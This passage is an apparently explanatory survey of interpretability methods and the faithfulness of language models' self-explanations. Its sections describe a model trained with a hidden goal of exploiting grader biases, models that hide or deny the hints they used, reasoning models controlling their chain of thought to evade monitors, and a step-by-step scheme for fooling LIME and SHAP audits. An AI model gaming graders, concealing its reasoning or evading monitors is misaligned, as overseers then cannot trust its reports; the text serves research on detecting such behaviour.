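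| Number just read | Brackets first | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Final answer | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the same answer, so we can't tell from the output which one the network uses. Hupkes and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict the brackets-first values from the network's activations and another to predict the running total. They kept the probes linear because a more powerful probe might do the arithmetic itself instead of finding the values in the activations.

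The probe results fit the running total better than brackets first. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for brackets first. But the probes did badly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, which should be easier with a running total. Their readings also changed a little with every symbol, whereas a true running total would stay the same until the next number. The network probably does something smoother that only approximates a running total.

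An accurate probe is weaker evidence that a network computes the information than Hupkes and colleagues take it to be. A probe could read an applicant's credit history perfectly from *v*, even though *v* has no effect on the score. Bau and colleagues point out that a layer of an image generator must contain information about every visible object, because the later layers draw the picture from that layer alone. The comparison between two strategies is better evidence than one accurate probe, since a running total would be of little use to a network that solved brackets first. To show that the network *uses* the total, someone would have to alter the total and check that the answer changes accordingly.

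Zednik considered it a significant weakness of probes that they offered no way to intervene. Researchers have since found a way to intervene, called steering. A linear probe identifies a direction in the space of activations, and a researcher can push the activations in that direction while the model runs. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried steering the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it operated live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that did not exist.

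A probe could often predict such a failure before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Steering corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, so the direction clearly affected behaviour. But steering became much less effective after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions, which makes it doubtful that the probe had found a general cause of the failures.

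### Activation patching and circuits: trace the effect

Activation patching is a more precise intervention. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

In the loan network, the refused applicant scores 0.5 and an applicant with both features scores 0.9. Copying *u* from the second run into the first raises the refused applicant's score to 0.8. So 0.3 of the 0.4 difference passes through *u*, and the other 0.1 goes directly from history to the score. Copying *v* instead leaves the refused applicant's score at 0.5.

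The result depends on what the researcher measures. Switching off *u* for the approved applicant leaves a score of 0.6, which is still above the bank's threshold of 0.55. Someone who checked only the decision would conclude that *u* did not matter.

Researchers use patching to find circuits, which are parts of a network that together carry out a recognisable procedure. One well-known circuit completes repeated phrases. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable or patch its parts and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the proposal is right.

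Patching works best when a few components produce most of the behavior and the researcher can build pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Neither condition held for the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied. Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the actions the agent invented, but not which property of the list was responsible. In half of the valid steps they examined, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history, so damaging the list changed nothing. Their best intervention on selected components fixed only 8.9% of the failures and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

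They also tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen. The model then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

### Sparse autoencoders: find better parts

Circuits are hard to understand if their parts have no clear meaning. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

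A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixed concepts. It converts the model's activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training makes the rebuilt version *x̂* close to the original while keeping most of the features at zero. A simple version minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

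where *aᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, which cannot be negative, and λ sets how heavily training penalises active features. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "Texas".

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a model at one point, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. A transcoder also produces a sparse list of features, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. It imitates a step of the computation, and researchers can replace that step with it.

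### Attribution graphs: connect the parts

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a particular prompt. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each graph explains the choice of one token. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues replace some parts of the model and freeze others:

| Part of the original model | Treatment in the graph |
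|---|---|
| Layers of neurons that process each token | Transcoder features replace them |
| Attention, which moves information between tokens | The method copies its pattern from the original run and holds it fixed |
| Normalisation, which rescales activations | Also held fixed |
| Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce | Unlabelled "error nodes" make up the difference |

With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on the next becomes a simple product. If a source feature *s* has activity *a* and its connection to a target *t* has weight *w*, then

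$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

A feature's input is the sum of the contributions it receives. In the loan network, the approved applicant's score of 0.9 is the sum of a constant 0.2, 0.3 from income, 0.1 from history and 0.3 from *u*.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program discards the weak ones, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. A person then groups related features by hand.

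On the prompt being studied, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error nodes correct every difference between them. The match is therefore not evidence that the two work in the same way. Without the error nodes and the frozen parts, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest tokens. So a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing features in the original and checking whether the effects match the graph.

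### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They roughly estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight", by their own judgment, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

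In the simplest case, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answers "Austin", which it might have memorised or worked out in two steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they ran a similar prompt about Oakland, found its California features, and put these in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

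The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time. *ADAG* (2026) notes that other researchers found a very similar two-step circuit in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the finding is not unique to Claude.

In another case, the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had candidate rhymes before it began the second line, not just when it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same kind of change at other positions did not affect the last word.

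They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two conditions that later work by Hanna and Ameisen set for claims of planning. The features must predict the word before the model writes it and must also causally affect that word, but a probe could meet only the first condition.

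*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts a medical case that was closer to a decision a user might care about. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, headache and nausea, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed a route through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When researchers intervened on that diagnosis, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis, a biliary disorder.

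Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data included documents saying that automated graders overrate certain kinds of responses, and the model gave such responses. For example, after writing a poem, it would add a verse about the poem itself. One feature for these grader biases was active in all 100 dialogues they tested, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the texts without the format. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

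The explanation was less complete for another behavior, recommending chocolate in recipes. The bias features had some influence, but stronger routes bypassed them, so a researcher who stopped at the first plausible circuit would have missed most of the cause.

The tests have weaknesses. The technique holds activity at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects are bound to appear. Researchers typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence, which makes the Sacramento swap more persuasive than a change in some other feature. Researchers have not yet agreed on how much such evidence is needed to support a proposed mechanism.

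### What the graphs miss

Because the method freezes attention, it cannot explain why the model attended to one part of a text and not another, which for many prompts is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph showed only that "Sally" had occurred earlier and left out the circuit that researchers had found with older methods.

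Error nodes can also hide a mechanism. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were almost all error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

A graph normally leaves out inactive features as well, and sometimes these matter most. For the refused loan applicant, *u* is 0, so the graph would omit it. It would show income adding 0.3 to the score and nothing counting against the applicant, even though the applicant was refused mostly because *u* was inactive. A researcher could find *u* by comparing the applicant with someone who was approved, which is how Ameisen and colleagues look for inactive features in Claude.

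The transcoder may also reach the right output by a different route from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activity in the substitute and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. Results like these are relevant to Páez's claim that true explanations of such models are out of reach, but finding a partly approximate mechanism does not settle whether that claim is correct.

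### Features and labels depend on choices

Training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder does not reveal a single correct list of features. Barez and colleagues list as a known problem that features can change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The features also depend on the size of the list. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders split the concept into even narrower features.

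Different transcoders can also give different graphs for the same behaviour. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a transcoder that spans several layers, and 3.7 steps with one transcoder per layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may merge steps that the model takes separately. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, notes that the graph is useful only if its features are meaningful concepts and not arbitrary directions.

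The labels come from people or other models, and both make mistakes. In Bau and colleagues' work, people who saw the 20 images that most activated one unit called it "sofa", while the automatic method, which used 1,000 images, called it "ceiling". Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even in simple addition. They thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it really responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They could correct this because they could check every possible sum, but nobody can check every possible input for a feature labelled "harmful request".

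Automation saves labour but still has limits. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label features and sort them into groups. It tested this approach on only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignores how the features influence one another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

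### One token at a time

A person usually wants an explanation of a whole answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examined how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. To cover whole responses, it merged the graphs for individual tokens into one graph per response, then matched concepts across responses to find which ones recur. The paper calls these findings descriptive, not causal. A merged graph covers more of the answer than a single-token graph does, but without interventions it shows only correlations.

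The same study shows how hard it is for outsiders to examine the models that people use. The models in its main evaluation had no public parameters or no suitable transcoders, so it analysed three small open models instead. One of those had no transcoder either, so the study used a related model in its place.

### Who can use the results

The main users of these methods are currently researchers and developers who have access to a model's parameters. They can remove a fault, as Bau and colleagues did with glitches in images, or look for a hidden goal. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular open models and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring the graphs. Researchers outside the large companies can therefore use the method, but only on models whose parameters are public.

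Ordinary users may benefit indirectly when developers fix a fault, but there is little sign that the explanations reach them. Lindsey and colleagues, Aghzal and colleagues and *Risk and Refusal* all present their analyses to other researchers, not to the person who asked the model a question. Someone who opened a graph on Neuronpedia would also find it hard to use. Even after a program has discarded the weak connections, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and Lindsey and colleagues say their interface takes time to learn.

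## Does a model's own account of its reasoning explain its answer?

People who use a chatbot rarely see a heatmap or an attribution graph. If they want to know why it gave an answer, they ask it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model's account of its own output a "self-explanation".

Each token that a language model writes depends on the text before it. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, is therefore part of what it computes the answer from, but a justification written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected both kinds of explanation by asking models either to think step by step before answering or to justify an answer they had already given.

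Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, but the user may see only the final reply. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have reasons to keep the raw chain private, such as the risk that competitors could train their own models on it.

Suppose the bank replaced its four-score table with a chatbot, and the chatbot's explanation to the refused applicant was "your credit history is too short". That could be true of the applicant without being the reason for the refusal, and there would no longer be a table to check the explanation against.

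### Rationalisation: what a person might have said

People do not always know why they did something, and when asked, they may come up with a plausible reason on the spot. Listeners still learn something from it. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) thought that explanations of this kind could be acceptable from a machine, and proposed that it could explain its behaviour as if a person had done it.

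Researchers built a system for Frogger, an arcade game in which the player has to get past cars and floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, and the researchers turned 225 of the players' comments into rules for generating sentences. A neural network then learned to translate each position and move into a suitable sentence. On three maps, 69% to 80% of its sentences matched the right rule, compared with at most 20% from always using the most common rule.

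This score measures how well the network reproduced what human players would say. Nothing in the training connected the sentences to the calculations a program uses to pick its moves. Ehsan and colleagues accept this, and say that people who need accuracy may have to use other methods as well.

Páez, who cites their proposal, argues that natural-language explanations in general look more like the causal explanations of science and everyday life than the output of any other XAI method does. They are not factive, however, meaning that they can be plausible without being true. The objection also applies to chatbots, which learned from human writing what a good explanation sounds like. But a separate network wrote the Frogger sentences, whereas a chatbot produces both the answer and the explanation with the same network. Its explanation could therefore draw on whatever produced the answer, and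 researchers have had to test whether it does.

### The hint test

The standard test gives the model a reason to change its answer and then looks for that reason in the explanation:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the case counts.
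4. The researcher checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2023. In some of their prompts, they put the correct answer to every sample question in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' written reasoning, which gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

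In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young (2026) points out in *Lie to Me* that the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space was probably not the cause. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although they had used one.

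Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The choice of judge certainly matters, because Young scored the same cases in two ways:

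| What the hint claims | Judge asks if the reasoning depends on the hint | Keyword search first, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

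The keyword search counted any recognisable mention as an acknowledgement. Nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A percentage from this test therefore means little unless the reader knows how the hint was worded and what counted as acknowledging it.

A model's final reply often omits information that appears in its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared only in the chain in 55.4% of them, and only in the reply in 0.5%. Young found a similar gap and interprets it as models suppressing what they had recognised. That interpretation may be too strong, because Young's prompts asked the model to select one of four options, and some replies may have left out the hint because they contained almost no explanation.

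### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model unless someone verifies it. They think it should include all the causally important factors, though not every internal computation, and that the answer should actually depend on the steps. They worry about how much research already relies on it. Of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

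In the main reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network does many things in parallel, so any readable account of it has to leave a lot out. When they ran the hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those chains.

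In one test, researchers replaced a model's whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model.

The models were also given more attempts, to test whether a later summary might include what the first had left out. Within 16 attempts, one small Gemma model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a data tag or a black square next to the answer. Repeated attempts are also little help to a user, who normally reads only one explanation.

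Their best evidence comes from mixing and matching questions and chains. Let *x* be the plain question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains that the model writes for each. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

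The indirect effect is how the model's answer changes when it receives the question without the hint, followed by the chain of thought that the hint produced. With the professor hint, this chain made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models, even though it did not mention the professor.

This is good evidence that such chains affect the model's answer, but it does not make them good explanations. The hint shaped an argument that pushed the model towards the hinted answer, yet a person reading the argument would not know why it favoured that answer. Barez and colleagues' condition that an explanation include the important causes seems right here, since the answer would have been different without the hint.

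The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But when they repeated two of their tests on chains of thought that contained no hint words, they got the same overall result.

### When the model needs the written steps

A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning. Harder tasks may require written reasoning. A typical language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation has to go through the text.

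Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the model could not have got to 30 in one step, it needed the written 13. Barez and colleagues accept that the text can be part of the computation in cases like this, and suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

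Even then, the steps may not mean what they appear to mean. A model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm and then use 13 cm without correcting the first figure. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which models solved more problems when researchers added meaningless dots, apparently because the extra tokens gave them more computation. Models trained on corrupted steps sometimes did about as well as models trained on correct ones. So a model's answer can depend on having the extra tokens even when their content doesn't matter.

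The newest models also seem to need written steps less. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that Astra was much better at controlling the contents of its chain of thought. OpenAI cautions that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

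Anthropic's evaluations still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, though the more powerful models do better. Google DeepMind does not regularly publish faithfulness results in its safety reports. It is therefore hard to say whether 2026 models' explanations are more faithful overall than those of earlier models.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from several tests, because each catches a different problem. Hints can reveal a justification that the model made up to fit its answer. Removing or changing steps shows whether the answer depends on them. Rewording the chain can expose information hidden in its exact wording, because the model then does worse at the task. None of the three companies currently reports results from all of these tests.

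### Comparing the explanation with the internal computation

In a few cases, researchers have been able to compare what a model wrote with what it computed. Barez and colleagues describe two of these cases, in which Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first was the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed that the model combined a lookup for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" with other features that calculated the sum. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as children learn at school. This resembles the Frogger system's rationalisations, except that nobody designed the model to produce them.

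The other prompt was a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including a value of 0.8 that led to 4. The graph showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to 0.8. Here the misleading account was a chain of thought written before the answer, so writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that it matches how the model reached its answer. Two prompts to one 2024 model cannot show how common this is.

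### Does the explanation help predict other answers?

A model's explanation of its own reasoning could misdescribe the mechanism and still help people understand how the model behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They avoided tests that use hints planted in the prompt, partly because newer models are swayed by these hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study.

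They tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then saw a patient who differed in one or two features and had to predict what the first model would answer. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

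$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The same test would work for the loan chatbot. "Your credit history is too short" suggests that the chatbot would approve the same applicant with a longer history, and the bank could run that case to check.

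All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% to 37%. The gain varied widely by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. All five predictors got the answer wrong for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again.

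Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models have any special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better for prediction in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which suggests some ability to introspect because these models write no separate reasoning that they could have consulted.

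The advantage is small, though. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations written by other models. Most of the predictive value therefore came from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer, which another model could write without access to GPT-5's internal computation.

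## Do explanations describe the model truthfully?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what a model does or computes, and plausible if it makes sense to its reader. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying digits was plausible but not faithful.

Plausibility is much easier to check, and researchers have often settled for it. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the experiments in the original paper on relevance propagation showed how good its heatmaps looked.

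A heatmap can highlight the right object without explaining why the model gave its answer. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows a photograph of a husky with two heatmaps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, so readers can't make this comparison.

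### Measuring faithfulness by deleting features

A common test deletes the features of an input in order, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features back, so the prediction should rise quickly. Researchers measure the area under each curve and often combine the two:

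$$\text{faithfulness} = \text{AUC}_{\text{insertion}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{deletion}}$$

The test is convenient because nobody needs to know the right explanation in advance. But the tester has to replace a deleted feature with something, which brings back the baseline problem. If "deleted" means "set to no", as in the occlusion example, only deleting income changes the refused loan applicant's score, so a ranking with income first does better on the test. If it means "set to yes", only deleting history changes the score, so a ranking with history first does better.

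*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment on real models in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value used to replace removed pixels. A picture with patches greyed out is also unlike the network's training images, so the network's output may drop because the picture is strange and not because important information is missing.

One way around this is to retrain the model without the deleted features. Krishna, Han and colleagues note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people who need post-hoc explanations often cannot retrain the model because they have no access to it. Retraining also produces a different model from the one they wanted to explain.

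These problems make some results hard to interpret. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of a random ranking. But the test filled the missing features with random numbers, so it is unclear how much of the poor score was due to SHAP itself.

Researchers still use the test widely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies it to language models by changing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the answer flips. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for the heatmap with the best score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that a high insertion score shows only that the remaining pixels are enough to produce the answer. The network may reach that answer through a different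 internal process than it uses for the whole picture.

### Measuring agreement on new inputs

A surrogate model makes its own predictions, so a tester can run it and the original model on new cases and count how often they agree. Rudin objects that if a surrogate agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives an explanation does not know whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

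Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same features. Suppose the bank's model approves loan applicants who have both a high income and a long history, and that all of those applicants own homes and no others do. A surrogate that approves homeowners would match every one of the bank's decisions, although the bank's model has no information about homes.

Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and it may depend only on age and criminal history, in a way that a linear model cannot represent. This objection does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which does not use a surrogate.

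### Measuring against a known answer

The most direct test is to build a model that relies on a known feature and see whether the explanation shows it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. For one defendant, LIME correctly gave race a weight of −0.42 and the other features an average weight of 0.

Researchers rarely know which features a real model uses, though, and a method that succeeds on a one-feature model may fail on a complicated one. They sometimes use human annotations instead, such as boxes drawn around the objects in a photograph, but these show what people consider relevant. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and score poorly against boxes drawn around the boats.

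Small models allow an exact check. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features:

| Feature A | Feature B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, A alone guarantees the result, because if A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. Yet SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.25. A scores 0 because fixing it raises the expected output by 0.25 when B is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 when B is known, and the two effects cancel.

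The arithmetic is correct, and the scores add up to the gap between 1 and the average output of 0.75. But it is a mistake, though a very natural one, to read a score of 0 as meaning that the feature is irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on which features are enough to guarantee the output. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that such corrections face a limit, because computing a score that always gives irrelevant features zero would require deciding whether each feature is relevant. That problem is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no efficient general method is known.

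### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. At each stage they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. A heatmap that stays the same throughout cannot be showing what the network learned.

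A second test used new networks, trained on images with shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of those labels right. These networks had memorised random labels, so their heatmaps should differ from those of networks trained on the real labels.

Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activity in a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

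Integrated gradients was harder to judge. After the researchers randomised many layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which keeps the outline visible regardless of what the network has learned. But the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking at the map would probably have missed these changes.

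Later researchers repaired some methods and refined the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that relevance propagation also kept the shape of a bird and that a modified version removed much of that shape. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the test's result depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. The test is now a routine check for new methods.

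Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would give different noise.

### Models that hide discrimination

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, and many of those copies do not look like real people. Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could take advantage of this:

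1. The lender builds a biased classifier that decides purely on race or gender.
2. It builds a second, harmless classifier that uses some unrelated feature.
3. It trains a detector to tell real records from altered copies.
4. It combines the three, so that real applicants get the biased decision and altered copies get the harmless one.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of defendants, of American communities and their crime rates, and of German loan applicants. They counted how often the explanation gave the harmless feature the importance that belonged to the sensitive one:

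| Data | Real basis of the decision | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The attack worked less well on SHAP when the harmless classifier used two features instead of one. It then moved race out of first place for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. SHAP's contributions must add up to the model's output, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

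The attack has limits. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the lender has to know which method the auditor will use. The versions built for SHAP also matched the biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real cases. The decisions themselves remain discriminatory, so an auditor who compared outcomes for men and women among real applicants would find the discrimination.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution* has since proposed a method whose scores stay within the range of the real data, which should leave less of a gap to exploit, and *SHLIME* (2025) a defence against this particular attack. The general problem remains unsolved. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites research on deceptive explanations from as recently as 2026.

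### When explanations disagree

Explanations can conflict even when nobody manipulates them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

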